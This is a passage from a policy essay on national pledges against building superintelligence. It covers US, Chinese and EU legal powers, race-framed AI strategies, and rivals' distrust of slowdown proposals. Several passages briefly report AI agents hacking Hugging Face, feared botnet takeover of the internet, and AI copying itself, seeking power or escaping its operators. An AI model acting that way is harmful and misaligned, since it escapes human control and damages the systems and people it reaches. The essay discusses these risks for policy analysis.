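Governments help many of these companies. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* describes Anthropic's contract and reports that Palantir and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had brought its model Claude into classified networks. Also in July, the Energy Department chose four federal sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where private companies could build data centres and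 power plants, and President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for such projects. American export controls also keep the best chips from Chinese competitors. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that local governments in China were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips.

This help gives a government some power over the companies even without a new law. For example, the government could lease federal land only to developers that accept the pledge. But the richest companies can buy private land and generate their own electricity, so they could refuse the conditions and carry on at greater expense.

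### What the Sanders-Casar bill would do

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the most complete attempt so far to write such a duty into American law. It would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying superintelligence or any system with one of the listed precursor traits. According to Reason, deployment includes internal use, so a company could not comply by keeping a forbidden model for its own researchers. An investor who paid for the work could also be guilty. The ban on possession would cover models that already exist. In their summary, Sanders and Casar wanted the new federal agency to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

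Stan explains that the bill would pause advanced AI until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, adds that each advanced system would need federal approval before deployment.

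Tying the end of the pause to staffing gives a lot of power to whoever makes the appointments. A president could prolong the pause for years by leaving the department half empty, or end it sooner by quickly appointing friends of the industry and having them publish lenient rules. The permanent ban on superintelligence would remain in either case, but the same officials would presumably decide which systems it covered.

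The bill sets prison sentences of up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. Reason objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A reckless person knows of a serious risk and goes ahead anyway. This standard seems justified for a superintelligence ban, because hardly anyone would intentionally lose control of an AI system, and a law that punished only intentional violations would excuse the most likely offenders. But the standard would be much harsher when combined with the bill's broad list of precursor traits, since an engineer could go to prison over a model that "could lead to" superintelligence.

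Some employees of the companies support the bill. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz, who spoke only for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, opposes the bill because he thinks a permanent and unilateral ban goes too far. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that the country may need a temporary pause, perhaps for several years. He has also wanted a federal AI agency since 2023.

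"Unilateral" is accurate for the first stage, because American companies would have to stop regardless of what China did. According to the sponsors' summary, the bill would also make it US policy to seek international agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence projects elsewhere. Marcus's objection to permanence is harder to answer. Congress could repeal the ban if researchers learned to control superintelligence, but the ban contains no test that would prompt a repeal.

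Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Casar's narrower proposal, a ban on recursive self-improvement until people have better control of the situation, might do better. He said on a podcast that it could win some Republican votes. Its condition makes it closer to a superintelligence pledge than the permanent ban is.

### Licences and rules on release

A licensing law is milder than a prohibition because it lets companies go ahead once they meet requirements. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill text that Representative Lori Trahan's office published in July, would license independent organisations to verify what frontier developers do. Its compute threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times that of the Sanders-Casar bill, but it counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training, so a company could not stay below it by splitting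 the work into stages.

The stage at which a company needs a licence matters as much as the threshold. Senator Josh Hawley's bill of September 2025 would set up a programme at the Energy Department to evaluate advanced AI. In the text on congress.wiki, a developer "deploys" a system when it gives someone access to it outside the developer's custody. A rule triggered by deployment in this sense would not cover a company that used a superintelligence only internally.

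California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives nobody the power to stop a training run.

### The June 2026 order and the withdrawn models

The US government has shown that it can act quickly without a licensing law. An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare,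 a publication on national security law, called the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

The episode weakens the claim that a government can't restrain a powerful AI company. Officials made Anthropic take its best products off the market for almost three weeks, and they did it without a new law from Congress and under a president who resists regulation.

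But they restricted access to finished models. Export controls apply when goods, software or technology go abroad, or when a company shares controlled technology with a foreign citizen inside the United States. An order could therefore severely disrupt a laboratory with many foreign researchers. But export controls would be a poor legal basis for stopping American citizens from training a model in Texas for their employer's own use.

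A system like this also depends on officials' discretion. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. Unless other governments know what the officials test for, they can't tell whether the officials would block a superintelligence or only models that embarrass the White House. The next administration could also drop the practice without repealing anything.

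### Procurement and Chinese controls

A government can refuse to buy from companies that break its rules. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards of truthfulness and "ideological neutrality". He could likewise require contractors not to build superintelligence. Losing even a $200 million contract would matter little, though, to a company that expected superintelligence to earn it trillions of dollars.

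China has stronger formal controls on what companies offer to the public. Under measures in force since August 2023, a provider of a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The rules mostly concern content, and Article 2 exempts organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. On paper, Alibaba could therefore train a superintelligence without meeting these requirements, as long as it did not offer the system to the public there.

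The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has also told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, the Financial Times reported in September 2025. The apparent aim was to help Chinese chipmakers. A similar instruction could be used against a superintelligence project, because a company needs chips before it can train a model.

### The companies' offers to slow down

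Before September 2026, some executives had said they supported slowing down if others did too. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, collected several of these remarks. In January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too. In February, Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. The others had not paused, so neither man had to change what he was doing.

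In June, Amodei argued that the government should be able to block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September, he wrote more urgently in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. Two things had persuaded him: AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and a swarm of AI agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

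Like Tabarrok, he saw little sense in a pause in 2023. But he called current models a "gold mine" for research on what can go wrong with AI, and thought an extra year or two before AI became critically capable could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan has three steps:

| Step | What would happen | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts get lasting, employee-like access to check a company's safety practices and training, and report incidents | Anthropic alone, for its own part |
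| Democratic coordination | Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress | The companies, with government support |
| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones | Rival states |

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which does not slow AI development by itself. Amodei also said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His plan therefore contains no promise to forgo superintelligence. It would give companies time to make each model safe and let outsiders confirm that they had. He wanted to do this without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead.

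Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination between companies would be "legally challenging". He was presumably referring to competition law, since rivals who agree to limit production may be forming an illegal cartel. A state could remove this obstacle by exempting safety agreements or by ordering all the companies to slow down at the same time. If executives mean what they say, an order would suit them, because no company would lose customers to a less careful one.

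Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but objected to letting the industry police itself, especially when Amodei's own company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In his newsletter, he pointed out that Amodei was very concerned but not concerned enough to delay the share sale (Karpf, 2026, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). He also attacked Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, arguing that banks listen to supervisors because the government can impose serious penalties.

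Karpf is right that an evaluator without legal powers can't make a company stop. But its access could still be valuable if a regulator had those powers, because the evaluator would know what the company was training much sooner than the regulator would. Anthropic's interest in the outcome is a reason to make its proposals law, so that they bind Anthropic as well as its competitors, but it isn't evidence that the danger is invented.

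On 29 September, about two weeks after the essay, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. According to the text quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*, "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each signatory promised to monitor its models during training and deployment, including for signs that they were hacking into other systems. Each also promised to have an internal team check that the controls worked, backed by outside audits and oversight by the company's board.

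The commitment left out the most important part of Amodei's second step, which was for companies to limit the pace of progress together. Each company is responsible only for its own models, and none has to slow down. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the commitment on behalf of the libertarian Cato Institute as a path towards self-regulation, though he thought other questions remained unanswered. The White House was considering whether to give the commitment legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. That would make the controls and audits compulsory, but a company could pass every audit and still be trying to build superintelligence.

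### A lawsuit and a public rebuke

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own executives that AI could threaten humanity.

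A judge can issue an injunction, a court order to stop, without waiting for Congress. But private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law must generally show that they have already lost money or property, and the worst harm in this case lies in the future. The judge might also rule that legislators should decide such a large question. Even a complete victory would bind only the five defendants, so Microsoft and Safe Superintelligence could carry on. The case may also discourage executives from giving warnings, because those warnings can become evidence against them.

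The Center for AI Safety organised the MisAnthropic Statement to pressure Anthropic through its reputation. The statement, published on 18 November, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because the company warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

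Investors didn't seem to mind much. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares the next day, in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever. Its shareholders could now lose a great deal of money if the company alone held back, which makes it riskier for a state to rely on the executives' goodwill.

### Who could stop a training run tomorrow?

An outsider can test any national pledge by asking which official could stop a training run tomorrow, and under what law. The deadline is deliberately short because political institutions move slowly. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares them to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. A bill still in committee will not stop a laboratory that expects to have superintelligence within days.

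| Place | Who could act fastest | Legal basis | What they could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The secretary of commerce | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Release and foreign access, but probably not domestic training |
| China | The Communist Party leadership, through a regulator | No specific law on training, but broad national security powers | Probably anything, including training |
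| European Union | The European Commission | AI Act | Sale in the EU, but not training before release |

In the United States, the president might try to go further by declaring a national emergency. But the main law for economic emergencies, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, requires a threat that comes largely from abroad, which hardly describes an American company's own model. The president can't simply seize a data centre either. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to take over the country's steel mills without Congress's approval, even though a strike threatened weapons production during the Korean War. A company might well comply with a request from the White House, as OpenAI did over GPT-5.6, but one that refused could probably keep its chips running while the dispute went through the courts.

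Chinese leaders face fewer legal obstacles to stopping a company's project. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the financial technology company Ant Group, publicly criticised China's regulators. The next month they summoned the company's executives, and the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's record share sale two days before trading was due to begin. Officials could presumably halt a training run at Alibaba just as quickly and cite the National Security Law of 2015, which provides for security reviews of important technologies. This freedom also makes a Chinese pledge hard for outsiders to rely on, because leaders could let a halted project resume without changing any law.

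The European Commission has a clearer legal basis for stopping a company but can only act later. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. If a model poses a serious risk across the EU, the Commission can require its provider to reduce the risk, restrict sales or withdraw the model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. France's Mistral could therefore train a superintelligence and use it privately before those powers applied, unless the French government found a national law it could use to stop the company.

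## Squaring the pledge with a national strategy to win the AI race

Even an official with clear authority to stop a training run may hesitate to use it if the government has told every agency to win the AI race. A state that pledges not to build superintelligence therefore has to check the pledge against its own AI strategy. The American and Chinese strategies differ greatly in tone, but neither government has ruled out superintelligence in the strict sense or made it a target.

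### What Washington intends to win

In January 2025, in his first week back in office, President Trump signed an order making it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). The White House published its main strategy, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), in July. In its introduction, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio describe "a race to achieve global dominance", compare it to the space race and call the plan "our roadmap to victory".

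The strategy is vague about what counts as winning. The three officials write that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap the economic and military benefits. A country could win that contest by selling more chips and applications than anyone else, without building anything smarter than people. But the first chapter opens with a different goal, that "America must have the most powerful AI systems in the world". This goal has no upper limit, so if a rival were about to build superintelligence, an official who took the goal literally would have to build it first.

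The plan never uses the word "superintelligence". It describes the inner workings of the most advanced AI as "poorly understood", but presents this mainly as an obstacle to using AI in defence and other work where lives are at stake. It recommends more research but does not discuss whether to delay some systems until that research succeeds.

Later orders also refer to dominance. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to use AI in science, and the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) gives "a race for global technology dominance" as part of the reason. An order the next month, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), links AI leadership to American "dominance across many domains". According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, Kratsios told Congress in January 2026 that the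 Action Plan's three priorities were removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology.

The US government's renaming of AI as "super intelligence" in September 2026 made these texts harder for foreigners to interpret. The White House website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* now says "America is in a race for Super Intelligence" and "We intend to win it." The new name covers everything that federal law already defines as AI, as the law firm Wiley confirms in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Kratsios had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new definition to Congress, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026). So the United States has no official position on superintelligence in the strict sense, but a reader in Beijing who takes the word in its ordinary meaning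 will think the country has announced a race to build superintelligence.

### What Beijing and London want

China's main domestic plan is the AI Plus initiative, which its State Council issued in August 2025. Its best-known targets are for the penetration of AI agents and other smart devices and applications to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, in fields such as industry, health care and public administration. The State Council did not set a target for superintelligence, or even for artificial general intelligence.

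China's Global AI Governance Action Plan is its diplomatic counterpart. The government published it at an event in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the American plan, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation there. The plan presents AI as an "international public good" and promises to help poorer countries build data centres and train staff. It calls for risk assessment and safety standards but proposes no limit on AI's capabilities. The official Chinese text that comes closest to addressing uncontrolled superintelligence is a 2024 safety framework from a national standards committee, which warns that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and seek power.

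China has competitive goals too. GZERO Media's *The US Finally Has An Artificial Intelligence Strategy (Sort of)* mentions China's 2017 plan to become the world leader in AI by 2030. In October 2025 the Communist Party's leadership called for China to seize the "commanding heights" of AI's use in industry, which is also a race, but one that a country wins by putting AI into factories.

Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 is typical of a middle power that fears dependence on others. The investor Matt Clifford, who wrote it for the government, wanted the country to be an "AI maker" with national champions at the frontier, and to expand its public computing capacity for AI research at least twentyfold by 2030. He did not set superintelligence as a goal, and most of his plan could go ahead under a ban like the one Alex Sobel proposed, but the government would have to tell the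 national champions how advanced their AI could be.

### How race framing obstructs a pledge

Describing AI development as a race that one nation must win makes any restraint look like a defeat. In May 2026, Trump was due to sign an early version of the June order on voluntary reviews of new models, but he cancelled the signing that day because he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", Fortune (2026) reported. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, while the final order allowed only 30, according to Tech Policy Press. If a voluntary review looked like a threat to the lead, a pledge not to build superintelligence would look like giving it up.

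The goal a government sets for AI also determines who has to justify their position on superintelligence. Suppose Estmark's strategy is to have useful AI in every hospital by 2030. A minister who wants to forbid superintelligence can argue that hospitals don't need it. If the strategy is instead to have the most powerful AI in the world, the same minister has to explain to the cabinet why Estmark should let another country win the race.

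Once a government has organised itself to win the AI race, many people have a stake in continuing. The Genesis Mission brings together 15 federal agencies, companies, universities and national laboratories. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Vance prefers working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Such a group could organise a halt if the president ordered one, but officials who have spent two years removing obstacles for AI companies would find it hard to restrict those companies.

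A race can also outlast the reason for it. The United States began the Manhattan Project largely because it feared a German atomic bomb. In November 1944 American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project soon afterwards, but almost everyone else stayed.

The conflict is a problem abroad because rivals read both the pledge and the strategy. If Trump pledged not to build superintelligence, Chinese analysts would compare the pledge with the website that promises to win a race for it. They would probably believe whichever text had money and staff behind it.

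Governments that see AI as a race can still cooperate, and these two set up their AI dialogue during this rivalry. Sam Altman, whose company has much to gain from the race, wrote in September that "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the same outlet that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that having "professed the value of AI for global competition" makes it very difficult for them to act aggressively together. A pledge not to build superintelligence would be that kind of aggressive joint action.

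### The chip rule before the Shenzhen summit

The United States already banned sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the chips' computing power from data centres in other countries. The Commerce Department announced a rule against such rentals in a release dated 15 November 2026, four days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

Overseas data centres that serve companies from countries including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba must now identify their end users, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Sellers also face extra licensing requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk that buyers will pass the chips on.

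The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the official reasons for the rule, which are to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions and to make the rules on renting chips match those on shipping them. Officials also said they wanted the world to adopt American technology for legitimate business, as long as nobody used it in ways that threaten national security. They did not mention loss of control or any wish to slow AI down for everyone.

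The timing may have had little to do with the summit. American investigators were looking into whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company, had diverted Nvidia chips to China. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before the rule, after scrutiny of his ties to a businesswoman who used to run Megaspeed. Bessent had publicly accused the Commerce Department of acting too late. His own department and the National Security Council then wrote the rule, although Commerce issued it. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen" the bureau issue a rule it had not written.

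But Trump treated chip restrictions as a message to Beijing. He suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed acting against Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. Beijing probably takes such restrictions as a hostile signal if an American president thinks it will.

If Trump had arrived in Shenzhen with a superintelligence pledge and asked Xi to match it, Xi's advisers could have pointed out that the United States had just made it harder for Chinese companies to catch up and was now asking them to promise not to. They would have been unable to tell a sincere American offer from a trick. Still, the damage was limited, since the meeting went ahead and Xi still asked for coordination on AI safety.

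A pledging state could keep its chip restrictions, and might need some of them. If every large data centre had to identify its customers, Estmark could find out that one of its companies was training a forbidden model abroad. The American rule currently protects the American lead. To fit a pledge, it would need a different stated purpose, such as preventing anyone from training superintelligence on rented chips, and the duty to identify customers would have to cover American ones too.

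### Is China racing for superintelligence?

Many Americans who defend race framing would say that the race already exists. In November 2024 the first recommendation of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence. In June that year the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had argued in his essay *Situational Awareness* that the United States needed a healthy lead over China, partly so that it could slow down for safety at the crucial moment. Dario Amodei also warns in his plan for pacing AI that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

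Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, has questioned this picture for years. In 2018 he and the philosopher Stephen Cave warned that talk of an AI race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing, because it encourages people to cut corners on safety and makes it harder to cooperate. In his 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he argues that there is little evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence, and that American leaders may prompt it to start by acting as if it already were.

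The two sides are partly arguing about different things. China's companies can be close behind America's without China's government trying to build superintelligence first.

There is good evidence that the companies are close. Kyle Chan and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute both measure the gap in months, and Alibaba has openly said it wants to build superintelligence.

There is much less evidence of a state project. People who believe there is one can point to a meeting in April 2023 at which the Politburo told officials to attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase is the usual Chinese term for artificial general intelligence, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of task. The AI Plus initiative two years later was about adopting AI, which fits Chan's view that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for general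 intelligence.

Planned spending supports the same conclusion. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years, and it later said it would spend more. A month earlier, OpenAI and its partners had announced plans to invest $500 billion in the Stargate data centres over four years, about seven times as much per year as Alibaba's original pledge. Companies don't always spend what they promise, and these announcements would not include a secret Chinese programme.

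China's behaviour over chips also suggests that its government is in less of a hurry than Washington fears. The H200 is the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies may buy with a licence. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while China built its own chip industry. He thought that industry was "probably many years behind". A government that expected superintelligence to decide the fate of nations within two or three years would presumably want every good chip it could get. China seems to accept weaker chips now so that it won't depend on American ones later.

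Bessent's remark about Chinese chips is in tension with his insistence that American laboratories must keep their lead. If China is many years behind in chips, the United States has more room for restraint than its talk of a race suggests. A defender of that talk could answer that models matter more than chips, and that Chinese companies stay within months of the lead partly by renting American hardware. The new rule should make renting harder, which would lengthen the lead and weaken the argument that America can't risk stopping.

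Ó hÉigeartaigh therefore seems right about the Chinese state, at least on the public evidence up to December 2026. That alone doesn't make an American pledge safe, because Alibaba could build superintelligence without a national plan, and Beijing could change its mind quickly. It might do so if it believed the United States was about to succeed. Chinese officials who read that America intends to win a race for superintelligence have a reason to join it.

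### Rewriting the American plan

The White House could adopt a superintelligence pledge and keep most of its Action Plan. Most of the plan's recommendations concern electricity, factories, training, government services and defence against attacks. The pledge would conflict with a few of the plan's goals and with the way some programmes work.

| What the plan contains | Does it conflict with a pledge? | What the government could do |
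|---|---|---|
| The goal of having "the most powerful AI systems in the world" | Yes | Aim for the best AI that stays within the pledge's limits |
| A search for federal rules that hinder AI development, so that agencies can revise or repeal them | Yes, if it reaches the pledge's own rules | Exempt those rules |
| Less federal money for states with burdensome AI laws | Yes, if a state helps to enforce the pledge | Exempt laws that carry out the pledge |
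| Research into "new and transformative paradigms" that make AI more capable | Partly | Fund it only below the pledge's limits |
| Faster permits and federal land for data centres | Only if tenants train forbidden models | Require tenants to accept the limits and admit inspectors |
| Efforts to counter Chinese influence in international bodies | Partly | Make an exception for talks on superintelligence |
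| Wider use of AI in health care, energy, farming and government | No | Keep it |
| More chip manufacturing in the United States | No | Keep it |
| Cyber defence and screening of orders for synthetic DNA | No | Keep it |
| Research on understanding and controlling AI | No | Expand it |
| Government tests of the most advanced models | No | Add tests for loss of control |

The last row is a small change with a large effect. The plan calls for the government to test models for their usefulness in cyberattacks and in making weapons of mass destruction, and to look for hidden flaws in foreign systems. It does not list the possibility that an American model might escape its operators' control. The same testers could look for that, and their results would help whoever judges whether the pledge can end.

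Two other recommendations would help a pledge, probably more than intended. One is for intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign frontier AI projects. The other is to explore chips that can report their location. Both are meant to protect the American lead, but they could also help the United States discover that a rival had started a forbidden project.

The plan calls for the armed forces to adopt AI aggressively and for data centres that even the most capable foreign governments can't break into. Soldiers could use existing models there without breaking the pledge. But a data centre built to keep out spies would also be a good place to hide a superintelligence project, so the pledge's rules would have to apply inside it.

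The new introduction might begin like this:

> The United States will lead the world in making and using AI that people can reliably control. It will not build artificial superintelligence (AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks), or let anyone under its jurisdiction do so, until people can reliably control it.

The pledge would be easier for a president to sign because it still lets the country compete. American companies could try to sell the best medical software, the cheapest chips and the most reliable agents. They would give up only the part of the race that leads to superintelligence, though that is the part OpenAI and Meta have told investors about.

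Rewriting the plan alone would leave the January 2025 order, and its official policy of dominance, in force. A president can amend an executive order in a day. Changing the Genesis Mission would take longer, because someone would have to review its projects for any that use AI to speed up AI research. The government would also have to remove the race slogan from the website, since anyone could cite it as a promise to build Super Intelligence, which would contradict the pledge.

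China would have less of its strategy to rewrite than the United States. It could keep all the AI Plus targets, since a factory can meet them with ordinary AI. The strategy neither requires Alibaba to build superintelligence nor forbids it, so China would have to add a limit but, unlike the United States, would not have to replace a goal.

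## Persuading rivals that the pledge is not a stalling tactic

A government that rewrites its AI strategy removes one reason for rivals to distrust its pledge, but they may still suspect that the pledge is a trick to slow them down while the government catches up or pulls ahead. Honest governments face this suspicion as much as dishonest ones, because both would announce the pledge in the same words.

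### The objection at its strongest

Suppose Estmark is eight months behind Corvania when it makes its pledge. For those eight months Estmark gives up almost nothing, since it couldn't have built superintelligence yet anyway. If Corvania halts in response, Estmark's engineers can study its published methods, recruit its idle researchers and buy more chips. Once they catch up, Estmark's government can say that circumstances have changed and drop the pledge. Corvania's security advisers can persuade the cabinet not to halt by showing how much Estmark would gain from doing this, even without proof that Estmark plans to.

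A pledge by the leader can look just as suspicious. Corvania's companies already sell the best AI, own the most chips and employ the most experienced researchers, and a halt would let them keep these advantages. It would also protect them from a surprise advance in Estmark, the event most likely to end their lead. If Corvania proposed a training limit just above its own best model, Estmark could spend years catching up with products that Corvania had already sold to the rest of the world. Corvania would also start the next stage ahead if it later persuaded the judging body that control was possible.

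Neither version requires anyone to lie at the start. Estmark's president may mean every word and lose the next election to someone who doesn't.

### Elon Musk and the pause letter

Musk signed the 2023 pause letter, but he had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, in Nevada on 9 March, about two weeks before the letter appeared. Critics concluded that he had wanted OpenAI to pause while he built a competitor. xAI had no model yet, so a six-month halt would have suited it.

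An innocent explanation is that Musk, who had warned about AI for almost a decade, may have wanted a pause but decided to compete if nobody agreed to one. Outsiders couldn't tell which explanation was right, because he would have signed the letter in either case. His signature also cast doubt on thousands of other signatories who had no AI company and nothing to gain from a delay.

### How Beijing and Washington received the 2026 proposals

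The same suspicion arose again in September 2026, when Amodei published his plan for pacing AI. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that he asked Washington in the same essay not to sell powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China. He thought these measures would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years, according to *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (People's Daily Online, 2026). He also wrote that pacing AI globally would require China's cooperation. A Chinese official could therefore find a plan to hold back China's progress in the same essay that invited China to join a slowdown.

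China's government responded within two days. Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Stan observed that the ministry was treating a chief executive's blog post as White House policy. President Trump had dismissed calls for a slowdown the day before. The state-run Global Times called the proposal a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

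The more serious Chinese argument was about the American companies' behaviour. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) lists Anthropic's recent deals for computing power, including $35 billion with Lambda, $45 billion with Nscale and more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the paper that the American companies were trying to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers for everyone else. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, thought no company would really slow down, because "They all want others to slow down while they keep running" (Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

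Some Americans said much the same. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, told the executives to stop pretending that their motive was "purely altruistic", and the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic. Other Americans had the opposite worry, that a slowdown would help China. Qi reported that Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, said the country could not have a moratorium without losing its competitive edge. Amodei told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China chose not to slow down.

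The Global Times is a government mouthpiece that chooses experts who agree with it, so its articles are poor evidence of what Chinese leaders think in private. But the strongest parts of its case are Amodei's own words and contracts that other newspapers had reported. A government that wants to slow down jointly with China while widening its lead should expect the same reply.

Chinese critics can distrust the person warning about superintelligence and still take the danger seriously. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told the Global Times that Amodei was protecting his company's advantage, but in April 2025 she had argued for building trust between China and the United States, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). *Superintelligence development* (2026), a February commentary in the state newspaper China Daily, warned that even small differences between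 a superintelligence's goals and human values could lead to catastrophe.

An even more authoritative warning came in November, in the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the warning was that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace considered this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, although the journal did not call for slowing down. Four days later Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but China's record of their meeting has little detail about them.

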